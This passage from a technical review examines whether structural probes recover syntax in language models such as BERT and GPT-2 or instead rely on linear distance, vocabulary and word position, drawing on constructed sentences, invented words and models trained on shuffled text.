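Another method looks for overlap between the directions that encode syntax and those that encode position. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, start from the fact that any matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The second rotation does not change any lengths, so they leave it out. The predicted distance is then

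Σₖ sₖ² (vₖ · (hᵢ − hⱼ))²

where the vₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and sₖ is the amount of stretch along each. They train one set of directions for several tasks, with separate stretches for each task. If sₖ is zero for a task, the probe ignores direction k for that task. If it is non-zero for both tree distance and linear distance, the two tasks share that direction.

They trained such probes on BERT-large with sentences from the English Web Treebank. The tasks covered dependency trees, word position, randomly generated trees and WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each structure had two tasks, predicting distances and predicting depths. A single probe trained on all eight tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.832 for tree distance and 0.976 for linear distance. An ordinary structural probe reached 0.843 for tree distance, so sharing the directions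 lowered that correlation only slightly.

The table shows how many of the 1,024 directions at layer 16 each task used. The last column gives the overlap expected if each task's directions were chosen at random.

| Tasks | Directions used by each | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance and linear distance | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Tree depth and word position | 62 and 14 | 10 | 1 |
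| Tree distance and WordNet distance | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |

The directions used to predict tree distance overlap with those for linear distance far more than expected by chance, but they do not overlap at all with those for WordNet distance. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the first overlap arises because which words share an edge in the syntax tree can often be inferred from their relative positions. However, 103 of the 126 directions for tree distance are not used to predict linear distance.

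The counts do not measure how much the tree distances depend on the 23 shared directions, some of which may matter far more than others. Removing those directions and scoring the probe again could test this. Limisiewicz and Mareček instead removed directions at random from a probe trained on tree distance alone. Removing a quarter of the directions reduced the probe's correlation from 0.842 to 0.800.

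Linear distance was easiest to predict at around layer 4, and tree distance at around layer 16 or 17. This is some further evidence that the tree-distance probe does not use position alone, since a probe that did should do best where position is easiest to read. The probe may still rely on nearby words, because information about more distant neighbours may also be easier to read in the middle layers, as Kunz and Kuhlmann found for BERT-base.

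### Accuracy by distance, depth and surprisal

Diego-Simón and colleagues measured recall by linear distance on the English Web Treebank, with 11,827 sentences for training and 1,869 for testing. They used vectors from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained the Polar Probe, a variant of the structural probe in which the direction of the difference between two word vectors represents the type and direction of the edge between the words.

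The probes recovered fewer edges at greater linear distances and when the head was deeper in the tree. Recall hardly changed with surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is in its context as the negative logarithm of its probability. If the probes had relied on familiar word sequences, they should have done better on predictable words, so this is some evidence that they didn't.

Long edges and deep heads can occur together, so their effects are hard to separate in simple plots. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether the Polar Probe would recover a given true edge. Its inputs were the edge's linear distance, the head's depth and the surprisal of both words. Linear distance and depth were the most important features, and recall was lower for longer edges and deeper heads.

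The forest's importance values show which features help predict the probe's errors, but not how many points recall drops with each extra word of distance. They also do not separate the effect of depth from that of sentence length, which was not among these features and could make parsing harder for other reasons.

### Differences between grammatical relations

Linear distance also varies with the grammatical relation, so a fall in recall could simply reflect a different mix of relations at each distance. Vigneaux and colleagues separated these effects by calculating recall at each distance for one relation at a time. They then fitted the curve

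recall = a + b ln d

to each relation at each point in the network, using only distances with at least five true edges. If b is negative, every doubling of distance lowers recall by the same amount, whether from 1 to 2 words or from 8 to 16.

The curve often fits well. The median share of variance explained (R²) is 0.777 for BERT-base and ranges from 0.588 to 0.752 for the other four models. The fit is nearly perfect for negation, auxiliaries and the verb "be" with an adjective or noun. However, these relations usually span short distances, and a curve fitted to only a few distances can match them closely by chance. The curve for passive auxiliaries, for example, was fitted to only three points.

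Clausal complements, such as says–works in "says it works", cover the widest range of distances of any relation, yet their recall barely falls as distance increases. R² is close to zero because there is almost no decay to explain, not because the points are scattered. If linear distance directly determined whether the probe could recover an edge, recall for clausal complements should fall steeply. It may stay nearly flat because relatively few verbs introduce such clauses, so the head is easy to identify even from far away.

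In all five models, recall averaged over relations falls steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. The changing mix of relations may explain part of this, because determiners and other short relations drop out of the average at long distances, leaving relations such as clausal complements.

The shape of the decay also depends on the type of grammatical relation. Vigneaux and colleagues grouped relations with similar curves and found two broad groups. One consists mostly of function words attached to nouns. The other consists mostly of relations with verbs as heads, and several relations that link two clauses cluster together within it. Two edges of the same length can therefore have quite different chances of being recovered.

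### Predicting accuracy from distance and head diversity

Vigneaux and colleagues also used a regression to predict the overall UASL of each of the 42 relations, giving more weight to relations with more edges. Two of the predictors were the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithm of linear distance. The third was the diversity of the words that serve as heads in the relation. For a relation in which word x is the head with probability p(x), they define diversity as

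H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

where Z(x, y) measures the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a relation has only two heads, each with probability 0.5. If they are unrelated, the diversity is 1 bit, as with ordinary entropy. If their similarity is 0.5, it falls to −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.42 bits.

| Model | R² | Mean log distance | Spread of log distance | Head diversity |
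|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.736 | −0.252 | +0.163 | −0.082 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.609 | −0.226 | +0.186 | −0.067 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.700 | −0.216 | +0.103 | −0.056 |
| GPT-2-base | 0.744 | −0.218 | +0.143 | −0.076 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.746 | −0.193 | +0.125 | −0.069 |

The coefficients have the same signs in all five models, and all are statistically significant except the one for the spread of distances in ModernBERT. For BERT-base, doubling the typical distance of a relation lowers its predicted UASL by 0.252 × ln 2, or about 17 percentage points. One more bit of head diversity lowers it by about 8 points.

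Converting BERT-base's regression coefficients to partial correlations gives about −0.8 between mean log distance and UASL, and about −0.7 between head diversity and UASL, with the other predictors held constant. Distance is therefore a slightly stronger predictor than head diversity.

Frequency explains little by comparison. Adverbial clauses are about as common in the development data as passive auxiliaries (293 edges against 286), but the probe recovers far fewer of them.

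The effect of head diversity suggests that the probes depend on vocabulary as well as structure. This need not conflict with the finding by Diego-Simón and colleagues that surprisal hardly matters, because surprisal measures how unpredictable one word is in its context, while head diversity measures the range of words that can fill a role. A relation can have varied heads even if each is predictable where it occurs.

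The regression compares relations, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from that of other differences between them. The longest relations mostly connect clauses, which could make them hard to represent at any distance. A pattern across relations also need not hold within each one, as clausal complements illustrate. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in the network, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

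### Longer edges in deeper layers

Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT-base are more likely to recover long edges. They connect this with *Derivational Probing*, which found that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. But that study grouped edges by their place in the tree and did not measure their linear distance. It compared edges between the root verb and its direct dependents with edges inside phrases, such as the one between a determiner and its noun.

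Someya and colleagues trained probes on weighted averages of all layers up to a given layer ℓ. They then calculated the layer at which each group of edges emerges, on average, from the UUAS at each step, S(ℓ):

expected layer = Σ ℓ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1))

If a group's UUAS rose by 20 points at layer 2 and by 10 points at layer 5, its expected layer would be (2 × 20 + 5 × 10)/30 = 3. The probes were trained on 40,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences with automatically generated parses. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, edges from the root verb had a higher expected layer than edges inside phrases for all four sentence types studied.

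Edges from the root verb also tend to be longer. In one of their example sentences, "The film received positive reviews from critics", their parse attaches "film", "reviews" and "from" to the verb, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The three edges inside phrases all join adjacent words. The difference between layers could therefore come from linear distance, tree structure or both. Comparing edges of equal length in the two groups would help separate these explanations.

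In GPT-2, however, the two groups of edges emerge at about the same layers. If long edges always needed more layers than short ones, GPT-2 should show the same order as BERT.

Distance also doesn't explain some variation within BERT. Someya and colleagues examined sentences with an attractor, such as "The authors beside the chef avoid spicy dishes", and checked whether BERT gave the grammatical verb form a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In BERT-large, the subject and verb moved close together around layer 5 in one successful example but only around layer 12 in a failed one, although they were four words apart in both sentences. In BERT-base, the failures instead tended to occur when edges from the root verb formed too early. These patterns rest on few errors, since BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17.

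### False links between nearby words

Lower recall on long edges is only weak evidence that a probe relies on linear distance, since the model may represent long dependencies less accurately. Diego-Simón and colleagues mention this possibility. They also note that the probe may have learned too little about long edges, because most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, and that the model might encode syntax in a non-linear way that a linear probe distorts.

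Converting predicted distances into trees may add to the problem. Removing the edge keys–big from the example sentence divides it into "The keys to the cabinet" and "are big", with ten possible pairs of words between the two parts. The spanning tree is certain to contain keys–big only if that pair has a smaller predicted distance than the other nine. Removing the edge between the first "the" and "keys" leaves only six possible pairs, so the true edge has just five alternatives. Long edges often connect large parts of a sentence, so there are more pairs that could replace them because of random errors.

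The edges that the probe adds by mistake would be more informative. The predicted and true trees have the same number of edges, so every missed edge comes with one false link. If the probe misses keys–big but gets the other five edges right, the false link must be one of the nine rivals, and only cabinet–are joins neighbours. A probe that ignored linear distance would choose this pair about one time in nine if all the rivals were equally likely. They are not quite equally likely, because a good probe should rarely link words that are far apart in the tree. But "cabinet" and "are" are three edges apart, while "cabinet" and "big" are only two, so syntax gives no reason to prefer cabinet–are. If probes consistently choose such pairs, they must be using linear distance or something closely related to it.

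The random forest and the decay curves both cover only pairs of words that share a true edge, so neither can show whether a probe links too many neighbouring words. A simple check would be to compare the number of predicted and true edges at each linear distance, and to report precision as well as recall. A probe biased towards nearby words would predict too many edges of length 1, which would lower its precision at that length.

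None of these studies seems to report such a comparison for ordinary text. Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that probes are more likely to link words that are closer together, but the direct evidence comes from their constructed sentences, in which the probes often attached a verb to the unrelated noun next to it.

### Removing too much

Controlling for linear distance can also make a probe look worse than it is, because syntax influences word order. In "the keys", for example, "the" stands next to "keys" because it is the determiner of "keys". A model could represent that grammatical relation, but a control that discards everything predictable from linear distance would discard much of the evidence for it.

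In the invented example from earlier, the predictions correlate with true tree distance at 0.85, so they explain about 72% of its variance (0.85 squared). Of this, about 39 percentage points are independent of linear distance, and the other 33 are shared with it. Ignoring the confound credits all 72% to syntax, while a strict control credits only the 39%. The correct figure could lie anywhere between them, because the shared part might come from word order, from a representation of the tree or from both.

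If every dependency in a language joined neighbouring words, linear distance would predict tree distance perfectly. Holding linear distance constant would then leave no variation in tree distance for a probe to explain, even if the model represented every tree perfectly. Real languages are less extreme, but the problem should be greater in those with short dependencies, such as Arabic, where linking each word to the next already recovers 57% of the edges.

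Removing directions from the vectors carries the same risk. If one deleted the 23 directions that tree distance and linear distance share in BERT-large, the probe's score could fall because the probe had been relying on position, or because the model uses some of the same directions to represent syntax.

A larger sample of ordinary text would make estimates of the shared variance more precise, but it would not show where that variance comes from. Identifying its source requires sentences in which the tree and the word order predict different edges.

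## Test sentences in which the nearest word is the wrong one

Researchers can construct sentences in which word order and syntax favour different edges, so that a probe relying on word order makes a predictable mistake. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues built a benchmark of 80,000 constructed sentences and used it to test probes they had trained on ordinary text. They measured accuracy as the share of predicted trees that contain the edge between a subject and its verb.

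### Four constructions

The sentences come from a small grammar with a shared vocabulary. Nested sentences have one to three levels, and three are already hard for people to understand. The nested examples below have two levels.

| Construction | Example | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Linear distance from subject to verb (4, 7 or 10) and number of attractors | Depth of the subject and verb |
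| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth and linear distance of each subject–verb pair, in opposite directions | Linear distance of the innermost pair (1) |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth of each subject–verb pair | Linear distance of every pair (1) |
| Adverb fillers | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Linear distance from subject to verb | Depth of the pair, and no attractors |

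Each prepositional phrase adds both distance and an attractor, so these sentences alone cannot separate the two effects. The adverbs add distance without adding nouns.

In centre embedding, one clause interrupts another. The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent. "Cat" and "chases" are five positions apart, and "mouse" and "moves" are nine apart, although that last pair is the closest to the root of the syntax tree.

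Linking each word to the next would recover every adjacent pair in the table and none of the others, so only the separated pairs can provide evidence that a probe has found syntax.

### Separated subjects and verbs

In the adverb sentences, three words of separation lowered subject–verb accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly for the Polar Probe, which also learns the type and direction of each edge. They suggest that this extra information makes the probe rely less on surface cues.

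Even a probe that ignored linear distance might lose some accuracy here, because more pairs of words could replace the true edge in the spanning tree. In "The mouse moves", only the–moves could replace mouse–moves, but in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", seven pairs could. Long strings of adverbs before a verb are also unusual in English.

In sentences with a single prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. A tree cannot contain a loop, so linking the verb to both nouns rules out the true edge between "mouse" and "cat". Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the probe also tended to lose the edge between the preposition and its noun. If "by" attaches to "mouse" instead, only three of the five true edges remain. One of them is mouse–moves,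 so this parse still counts as correct on the subject–verb measure, which can therefore understate how often the attractor, here "cat", causes an error.

The errors were less common in BERT-large than in the two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. People also make mistakes when another noun comes between a subject and its verb, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial because of where the probes fail, and they treat the errors after a single prepositional phrase as a clear difference between probes and people.

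Besides linear distance, the grammatical forms of the words affect these errors. The Polar Probe did worse when the last attractor had the same grammatical number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when it differed, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". The two sentences have the same word order and linear distances, so the difference must come from the words. A noun appears to compete less with the subject when it does not agree with the verb. The probe also made more errors when the verb had the wrong form for its subject, again with no change in word order.

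### Adjacent pairs at different depths

Within a centre-embedded sentence, the probe recovered the inner subject–verb pairs better than the outer ones. In ordinary text, accuracy falls with both tree depth and linear distance. Here, the inner pairs are deeper in the tree but their words are closer together, and distance has the larger effect.

The number of competing pairs cannot explain this result. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", nine other pairs could replace fox–chases in the spanning tree, but only five could replace cat–moves. Random errors should therefore affect the inner edge more often, yet the probe recovers it better than the outer edge.

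Nesting depth affected accuracy even when linear distance was constant. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared the innermost pair, whose words are always adjacent, across sentences with different numbers of nested clauses, and accuracy fell as nesting increased. Distances between the raw activations did as well as the trained probes on these pairs. The researchers attribute this to the words being adjacent.

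Word position and sentence length also change in this comparison. With one, two or three nested clauses, the sentence has 7, 11 or 15 words, and the innermost subject is the 5th, 8th or 11th word. Any of these differences could explain the fall in accuracy. The fall does show that the probe was not simply linking each word to the next, since that would have found the pair every time.

Right-branching sentences avoid the problem with length because each contains several pairs to compare. Accuracy again declined with depth, but it was higher at the beginning and end of the sentence than in the middle. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this pattern to human memory for lists, in which the first and last items are easiest to recall. Depth increases from left to right in these sentences, so the improvement at the end suggests that position also matters.

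### Three explanations for the errors

Diego-Simón and colleagues give three possible reasons for the probes' failures: training data with few long edges, a non-linear encoding of syntax, and errors by the model itself. These explanations make different predictions, but the benchmark results alone cannot distinguish between them.

If the training data are responsible, the same linear probe should improve after training on text with more long edges and attractors. Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend training on constructed sentences. But in their sentences with prepositional phrases, the subject is always the second word and its verb is always the last, so a probe could get a perfect score by learning those positions instead of syntax. It would be fairer to train the probe on some constructions and test it on others, with an untrained network for comparison.

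Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, propose a related method called extrapolation splits, in which the test examples are harder than the training examples. They rank difficulty by linguistic, statistical and learning-related criteria, and argue that such tests can help show whether a probe decodes linguistic knowledge or learns its task from shallow features. For linear distance, one could train a structural probe on sentences with only short edges and test it on sentences with long ones. If the probe recovered the long edges, a preference for nearby words could not explain its success.

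Failure on such a split would be harder to interpret. Short edges might not give the probe enough information to find the directions that encode long ones, even if the model's vectors contain those directions. Training on hard sentences as well would show whether a linear map can recover the long edges.

If the encoding is non-linear, a suitable non-linear probe should make fewer attractor errors than a linear probe after the same training. It would also have to make fewer than an identical probe on an untrained network, because a flexible probe might learn to parse the sentences by itself.

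The model's own predictions provide a test of the third explanation. If a model regularly confuses the subject with the attractor, it should choose the wrong verb form when the two nouns differ in number. When both nouns are singular, a model that picks the wrong one still produces the right verb. Someya and colleagues found that BERT-large chose the wrong form in only 17 of 1,000 sentences with an attractor. This makes model error an unlikely explanation for frequent parsing failures in BERT, though those failures occurred on different sentences.

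### Sentences with invented words

In an older experiment, reported in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in test sentences from the English Web Treebank with invented words, wherever one with the right grammatical form was available. "The keys to the cabinet are big" might become "The flirps to the dreng are blice". They call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. The word order, tree, sentence length and linear distances remain the same.

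They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They scored the first, the structural probe, by distance Spearman. The second used the same kind of matrix, but they trained it as a parser and scored it by UUAS. If the probes had relied only on syntax, replacing the words should not have changed their scores.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also introduced a baseline that uses only word position and sentence length. For each length, it finds the pairs of positions most often linked by an edge in the training data and joins them into a single tree. Every seven-word sentence therefore gets the same tree. For sentences longer than 40 words, where data are scarce, the baseline uses the chain.

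The structural probe on BERT had a distance Spearman only 0.078 higher than this chain baseline with ordinary words, and 0.037 higher with invented words. The baseline ignores the words, so its score stayed the same and BERT's fell by 0.041. RoBERTa's lead fell by 0.057, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the baseline's 0.584.

The parser-style probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across the three models but stayed above all the baselines. On BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than the same probe on context-free word vectors combined with BERT's position vectors. The results therefore depend heavily on the measure. The probe keeps little of its advantage over position and length when measured by distance Spearman, but it keeps a large advantage over word identity and position when measured by UUAS.

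A fixed tree for each length can score so well partly because the target is simple. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees when edges have no direction or label, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 possible relation labels, there are over a billion.

The experiment shows that the probes use vocabulary, but it does not cleanly measure how well they recover syntax without it. Function words such as "the" and "to" remain in place, and endings such as "-s" and "-ing" still indicate word class. A probe could use both to apply simple attachment rules.

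The invented words may also have lowered the scores because models usually split unfamiliar words into pieces more often than familiar ones. When a model split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector, and the word's ending may be in a later piece. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the first piece's vector cannot contain information about a later piece, which could partly explain why GPT-2 fell below the chain. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the models know. They say that a fair test would also train the probes on invented words, but they did not have enough of them.

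Their result seems to conflict with the later finding that surprisal hardly affects accuracy. In the constructed sentences with one prepositional phrase, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly with the verb's surprisal and fell slightly with the subject's. They infer that probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep dependencies.

The two findings concern different properties of words. A familiar word can be very surprising in its context and still have a vector that identifies it as a noun or a verb. An invented word has no learned meaning, so the model has to infer its class from its ending and context. A probe that relies on word class could therefore do well on "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of grammatical nonsense, and badly on a sentence of invented words. The 2025 result suggests that the probe's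 accuracy does not come mainly from predictable word sequences, but it does not contradict the evidence that probes use vocabulary.

### Memorised word pairs

Probes can also exploit vocabulary by memorising their training examples. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for this in 17 edge-probing datasets. In this kind of probing, a classifier receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as a word's class or the relation between two words. Despite the name, most of these tasks do not involve edges in a dependency tree.

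They counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, since a classifier could label these correctly by memorization. They then removed these items and compared trained BERT with a BERT with random weights. The table gives accuracies on the remaining items for three tasks from the English Web Treebank.

| Task | Items removed | Linear classifier, trained / random BERT | One hidden layer, trained / random BERT |
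|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 89.7% | 79.7% / 25.9% | 79.9% / 31.5% |
| Type of relation between two linked words | 38.0% | 69.4% / 32.6% | 80.6% / 42.4% |
| Whether two words share an edge | 42.4% | 66.5% / 62.7% | 79.3% / 72.7% |

Removing the memorisable items reduced accuracy far more for the random network than for the trained one when the task was to predict word class or relation type. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets are a major reason why random networks can appear to do almost as well as trained ones. But the gap between the two networks remained small for predicting edges, the task closest to structural probing. On the Penn Treebank, the linear classifier was slightly more accurate with a random version of RoBERTa (64.2%) than with the trained one (63.9%).

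The classifier's input helps explain the small gap. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the two words' vectors before classifying them. A linear classifier on an average can only add a score for one word to a score for the other. It can learn that some words are more likely than others to belong to a linked pair, but it cannot test whether two particular words fit together. A structural probe takes the difference between the vectors and squares the result, so the small gap is weak evidence of what such a probe could recover.

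Removing memorised pairs also fails to control for linear distance, the main confound in structural probing. The words in a new pair can still be adjacent, and a random BERT still receives position vectors. The study therefore tests for only one heuristic, the memorisation of word pairs.

### Sentence pairs with equal tree distances

Some researchers hold the annotated tree distance constant and vary a grammatical property that the annotation does not record. If linear distance is also constant, neither distance can explain a change in the probe's output. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him". Universal Dependencies gives both sentences the same tree. In generative syntax, a family of theories that gives sentences more layers of structure, "to annoy him" has an extra layer after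 "wanted" that it lacks after "seemed", so "they" should be farther from the words in that phrase in the first sentence.

Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences and applied structural probes to eight language models. The table shows the average predicted distances.

| Word pair | Tree distance | With verbs like "wanted" | With verbs like "seemed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
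| they – to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they – him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy – him (control) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances were longer after "wanted", as predicted, and the control pair showed no difference. Linear distance cannot explain the difference, because the compared sentences differ only in the main verb. The object was sometimes a phrase such as "the car" instead of a pronoun, so Kennedy included linear distance in the statistical analysis of the affected pairs.

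The evidence is weaker for "to", where the difference was significant in only two of the eight models. Kennedy also excluded word pairs that the probe had parsed wrongly, which removed more of the "seemed" sentences. Wrongly parsed pairs probably have larger predicted distances, so excluding them could make the "seemed" average too low. To account for the whole difference, the extra excluded pairs would need an average predicted distance of over 14 for they–annoy, which is implausible, but only about 5 for they–to.

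The design does not control for the meaning of the main verb. In GPT-2 and the Qwen models, which process text from left to right, "they" has the same vector in both sentences because it comes first. Any difference must therefore come from the later word's vector, which can contain information about whether the main verb was "wanted" or "seemed". Kennedy accepts that the effect could come from meaning as well as structure, but argues that the two cannot be fully separated.

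In 2026, Chen and Chin tested 13 models on questions with three kinds of embedded clause. They examined the tree distance from the embedded subject to its verb, which is always 1 in the intended parse, and from "what" to the embedded subject, which is always 2.

| Clause type | Example | Linear distance, embedded subject to verb | Linear distance, "what" to embedded subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | 4 |
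| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 4 |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 1 | 4 |

The predicted distance between the embedded subject and verb was shorter in finite clauses than in the bare clause, and longer in infinitival ones. This held in all 13 models, at a majority of layers. Typical changes were 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of about 2 to 3. Chen and Chin argue that linear distance cannot explain changes in both directions.

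However, linear distance could explain half of this result. The word "to" separates the subject and verb in the infinitival clause, so a probe sensitive to linear distance would predict a longer distance there. Only the finite clause provides evidence against linear distance, because its subject and verb are adjacent, as they are in the bare clause.

Chen and Chin's control for the main verb's meaning does not strengthen the comparison between finite and bare clauses, which have equal linear distances. They used "expect" in both the finite and the infinitival sentences, and the infinitival distance was again longer in every model, but these two clause types differ in linear distance. "Expect" cannot take a bare clause, so the comparison between finite and bare clauses still used different verbs. In four of the 13 models, the finite distance was now slightly longer than the bare one.

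The distance from "what" to the embedded subject is a better comparison, because the linear distance between them is 4 in all three clause types. Every model predicted a longer distance in finite clauses than in bare ones, typically by 0.1 to 0.5. The pronoun also changes from "him" to "he", which could affect the result. Some embedded subjects were nouns such as "the student", which have the same form in both clauses, so analysing these separately would remove that difference.

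Chen and Chin also left the words unchanged and replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb with one from a sentence of another type, then let the model process the rest of the sentence. For example, they inserted the vector for "think" into "What did she expect him to eat?" They predicted that this would increase the distance from "what" to "him" and reduce the distance from "him" to "eat", and that the reverse replacement would have the opposite effects.

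All four predicted changes occurred in eight of the 13 models, usually with a size of 0.2 to 0.6. Replacing a verb with another of the same type had much smaller effects in most models. Word position, sentence length and linear distance were identical before and after the replacement, so none of them can explain the changes. The probe's output must also depend on information about the kind of clause that the main verb introduces. The other five models departed from the predictions, and Chen and Chin have no explanation for why those five did.

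## Models trained on shuffled text, and languages with freer word order

Researchers can also train a language model on text whose word order no longer reflects syntax. If a probe still scores well on that model, most of its score must come from something other than learned grammar. Comparing languages is a related test, because linear distance predicts the syntax tree better in some languages than in others.

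### Parsing probes on shuffled models

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of each sentence so that none kept its original position. In other versions, they shuffled groups of two, three or four consecutive words but kept the order within each group. As a further baseline, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removed any information about which words occur together.

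They then trained probes to find the head of each word in ordinary sentences. The table gives unlabelled attachment scores (UAS), the share of words attached to the correct head. Unlike UUAS, UAS considers the direction of each edge.

| Training text | Penn Treebank, linear probe | Penn Treebank, probe with hidden layers | English Web Treebank, linear probe | English Web Treebank, probe with hidden layers |
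|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.5% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 80.4% |
| Groups of four words shuffled | 66.5% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 78.0% |
| Groups of two words shuffled | 64.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 78.2% |
| Single words shuffled | 57.2% | 79.4% | 56.2% | 69.3% |
| Random words | 57.3% | 80.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

On the Penn Treebank, training on normal text instead of random words raises the linear probe's score by only about 9 points and the other probe's by about 7. The random text contained no grammar, so the rest of the score must come from word identity, position and what the probes learned from the parsed sentences. The English Web Treebank results are less reliable because some varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs.

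A stronger parser removed the difference. With a full neural parser on top of the vectors, the model trained on shuffled words scored 95.9% on the Penn Treebank and the normal model 95.4%. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the parser did most of the learning itself.

The models' predictions differ much more. Sinha and colleagues hid a verb in sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct singular or plural form the higher probability. The normal model was right in 91.2% of cases, the model trained on shuffled groups of four words in 66.9%, and the one trained on shuffled single words in 59.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Shuffling groups of four words lowered agreement accuracy by 24 points but did not lower the score on the linear parsing probe for the Penn Treebank, so a parsing probe can evidently fail to detect a large loss of grammatical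 ability.

On the TreeDepth task of Conneau and colleagues, the model trained on shuffled words scored higher than the normal model (40.2% against 36.0%). The shuffled model also predicted sentence length better (88.3% against 78.9%), but that cannot explain its advantage, since length alone barely helps predict tree depth in this version of the task. Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. When the task was to identify which word from a fixed list occurs in the sentence, the shuffled model scored 64.0% and the normal model 31.8%. These probes used only the final layer, where a normally trained model may keep less information about individual words.

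### How word order survives shuffling

Shuffling does not necessarily remove all information about word order. Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could be rearranged in the same way. A model that inferred a sentence's length could, in principle, learn to undo the shuffling. The researchers trained another model with varied seeds and found little difference on most language-understanding tasks, but they did not compare the two models on the parsing probes.

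Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, identified three other sources of order information. The first is the timing of the shuffle. The original study shuffled words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a word split into several tokens stayed together and in order. A model can learn from these words that neighbouring positions belong together, and apply this to other words.

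The second is chance. If all orders of an n-word sentence are equally likely, two neighbouring words stay next to each other in the same order with probability 1/n. This is 5% for a 20-word sentence and 20% for a 5-word sentence, so shorter sentences keep a larger share of their neighbouring pairs on average.

The third is sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, partly because genres differ in both vocabulary and sentence length. Late positions exist only in long sentences, so position can help predict a word even if the order within each sentence is random.

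Suppose a corpus has sentences of 5 and 20 words, with equally many words in each kind, and therefore four short sentences for every long one. Suppose also that 80% of the words in short sentences come from group A and 80% of those in long sentences from group B. At each of the first five positions, the probability of a word from group A is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

From position 6 onwards, it is only 0.2. A model that fills in missing words can use this difference, so training favors different vectors for early and late positions. With many different sentence lengths, the change would be gradual, and nearby positions would get similar vectors.

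Ravishankar and colleagues tested this mechanism with small models. They first shuffled words across a whole corpus while keeping the original sentence lengths, which removed any link between length and vocabulary. The learned position vectors showed no pattern. They then divided the vocabulary into two halves and drew 80% of the words in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other. This time the position vectors showed patterns, although the words were still in random order.

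A model can therefore learn from sentence length roughly how early or late a position is, but not that subjects precede verbs. This distinction also matters for tests of the full-sized models. Ravishankar and colleagues used linear regression to predict a word's position in a normal sentence from its final-layer vector. The regression explained 68% of the variance in position for the normal model, 60% for the one trained on shuffled words and 3% for one trained without position vectors. Since the input includes position vectors, the 60% shows that position remains readable after twelve layers, not that the model learned English word order.

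A model trained on shuffled text is a useful control for word order because its vectors contain position and vocabulary but much less grammar than a normal model's. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a bilinear probe on such models and compared its accuracy at each linear distance with its accuracy on the normal model. Accuracy was closest to normal on edges between neighbouring words. They attribute this to a bias toward adjacent words, which also appears in the shuffled-text model's attention from the first layer. A high overall parsing score can therefore hide a greater loss on long edges.

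It remains unclear how much each source of order information contributes. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same models on word analogies and found that shuffling sometimes lowered performance slightly and sometimes raised it slightly. It says the proposed explanations, including incomplete shuffling, have not yet been widely validated.

### A structural probe at chance level

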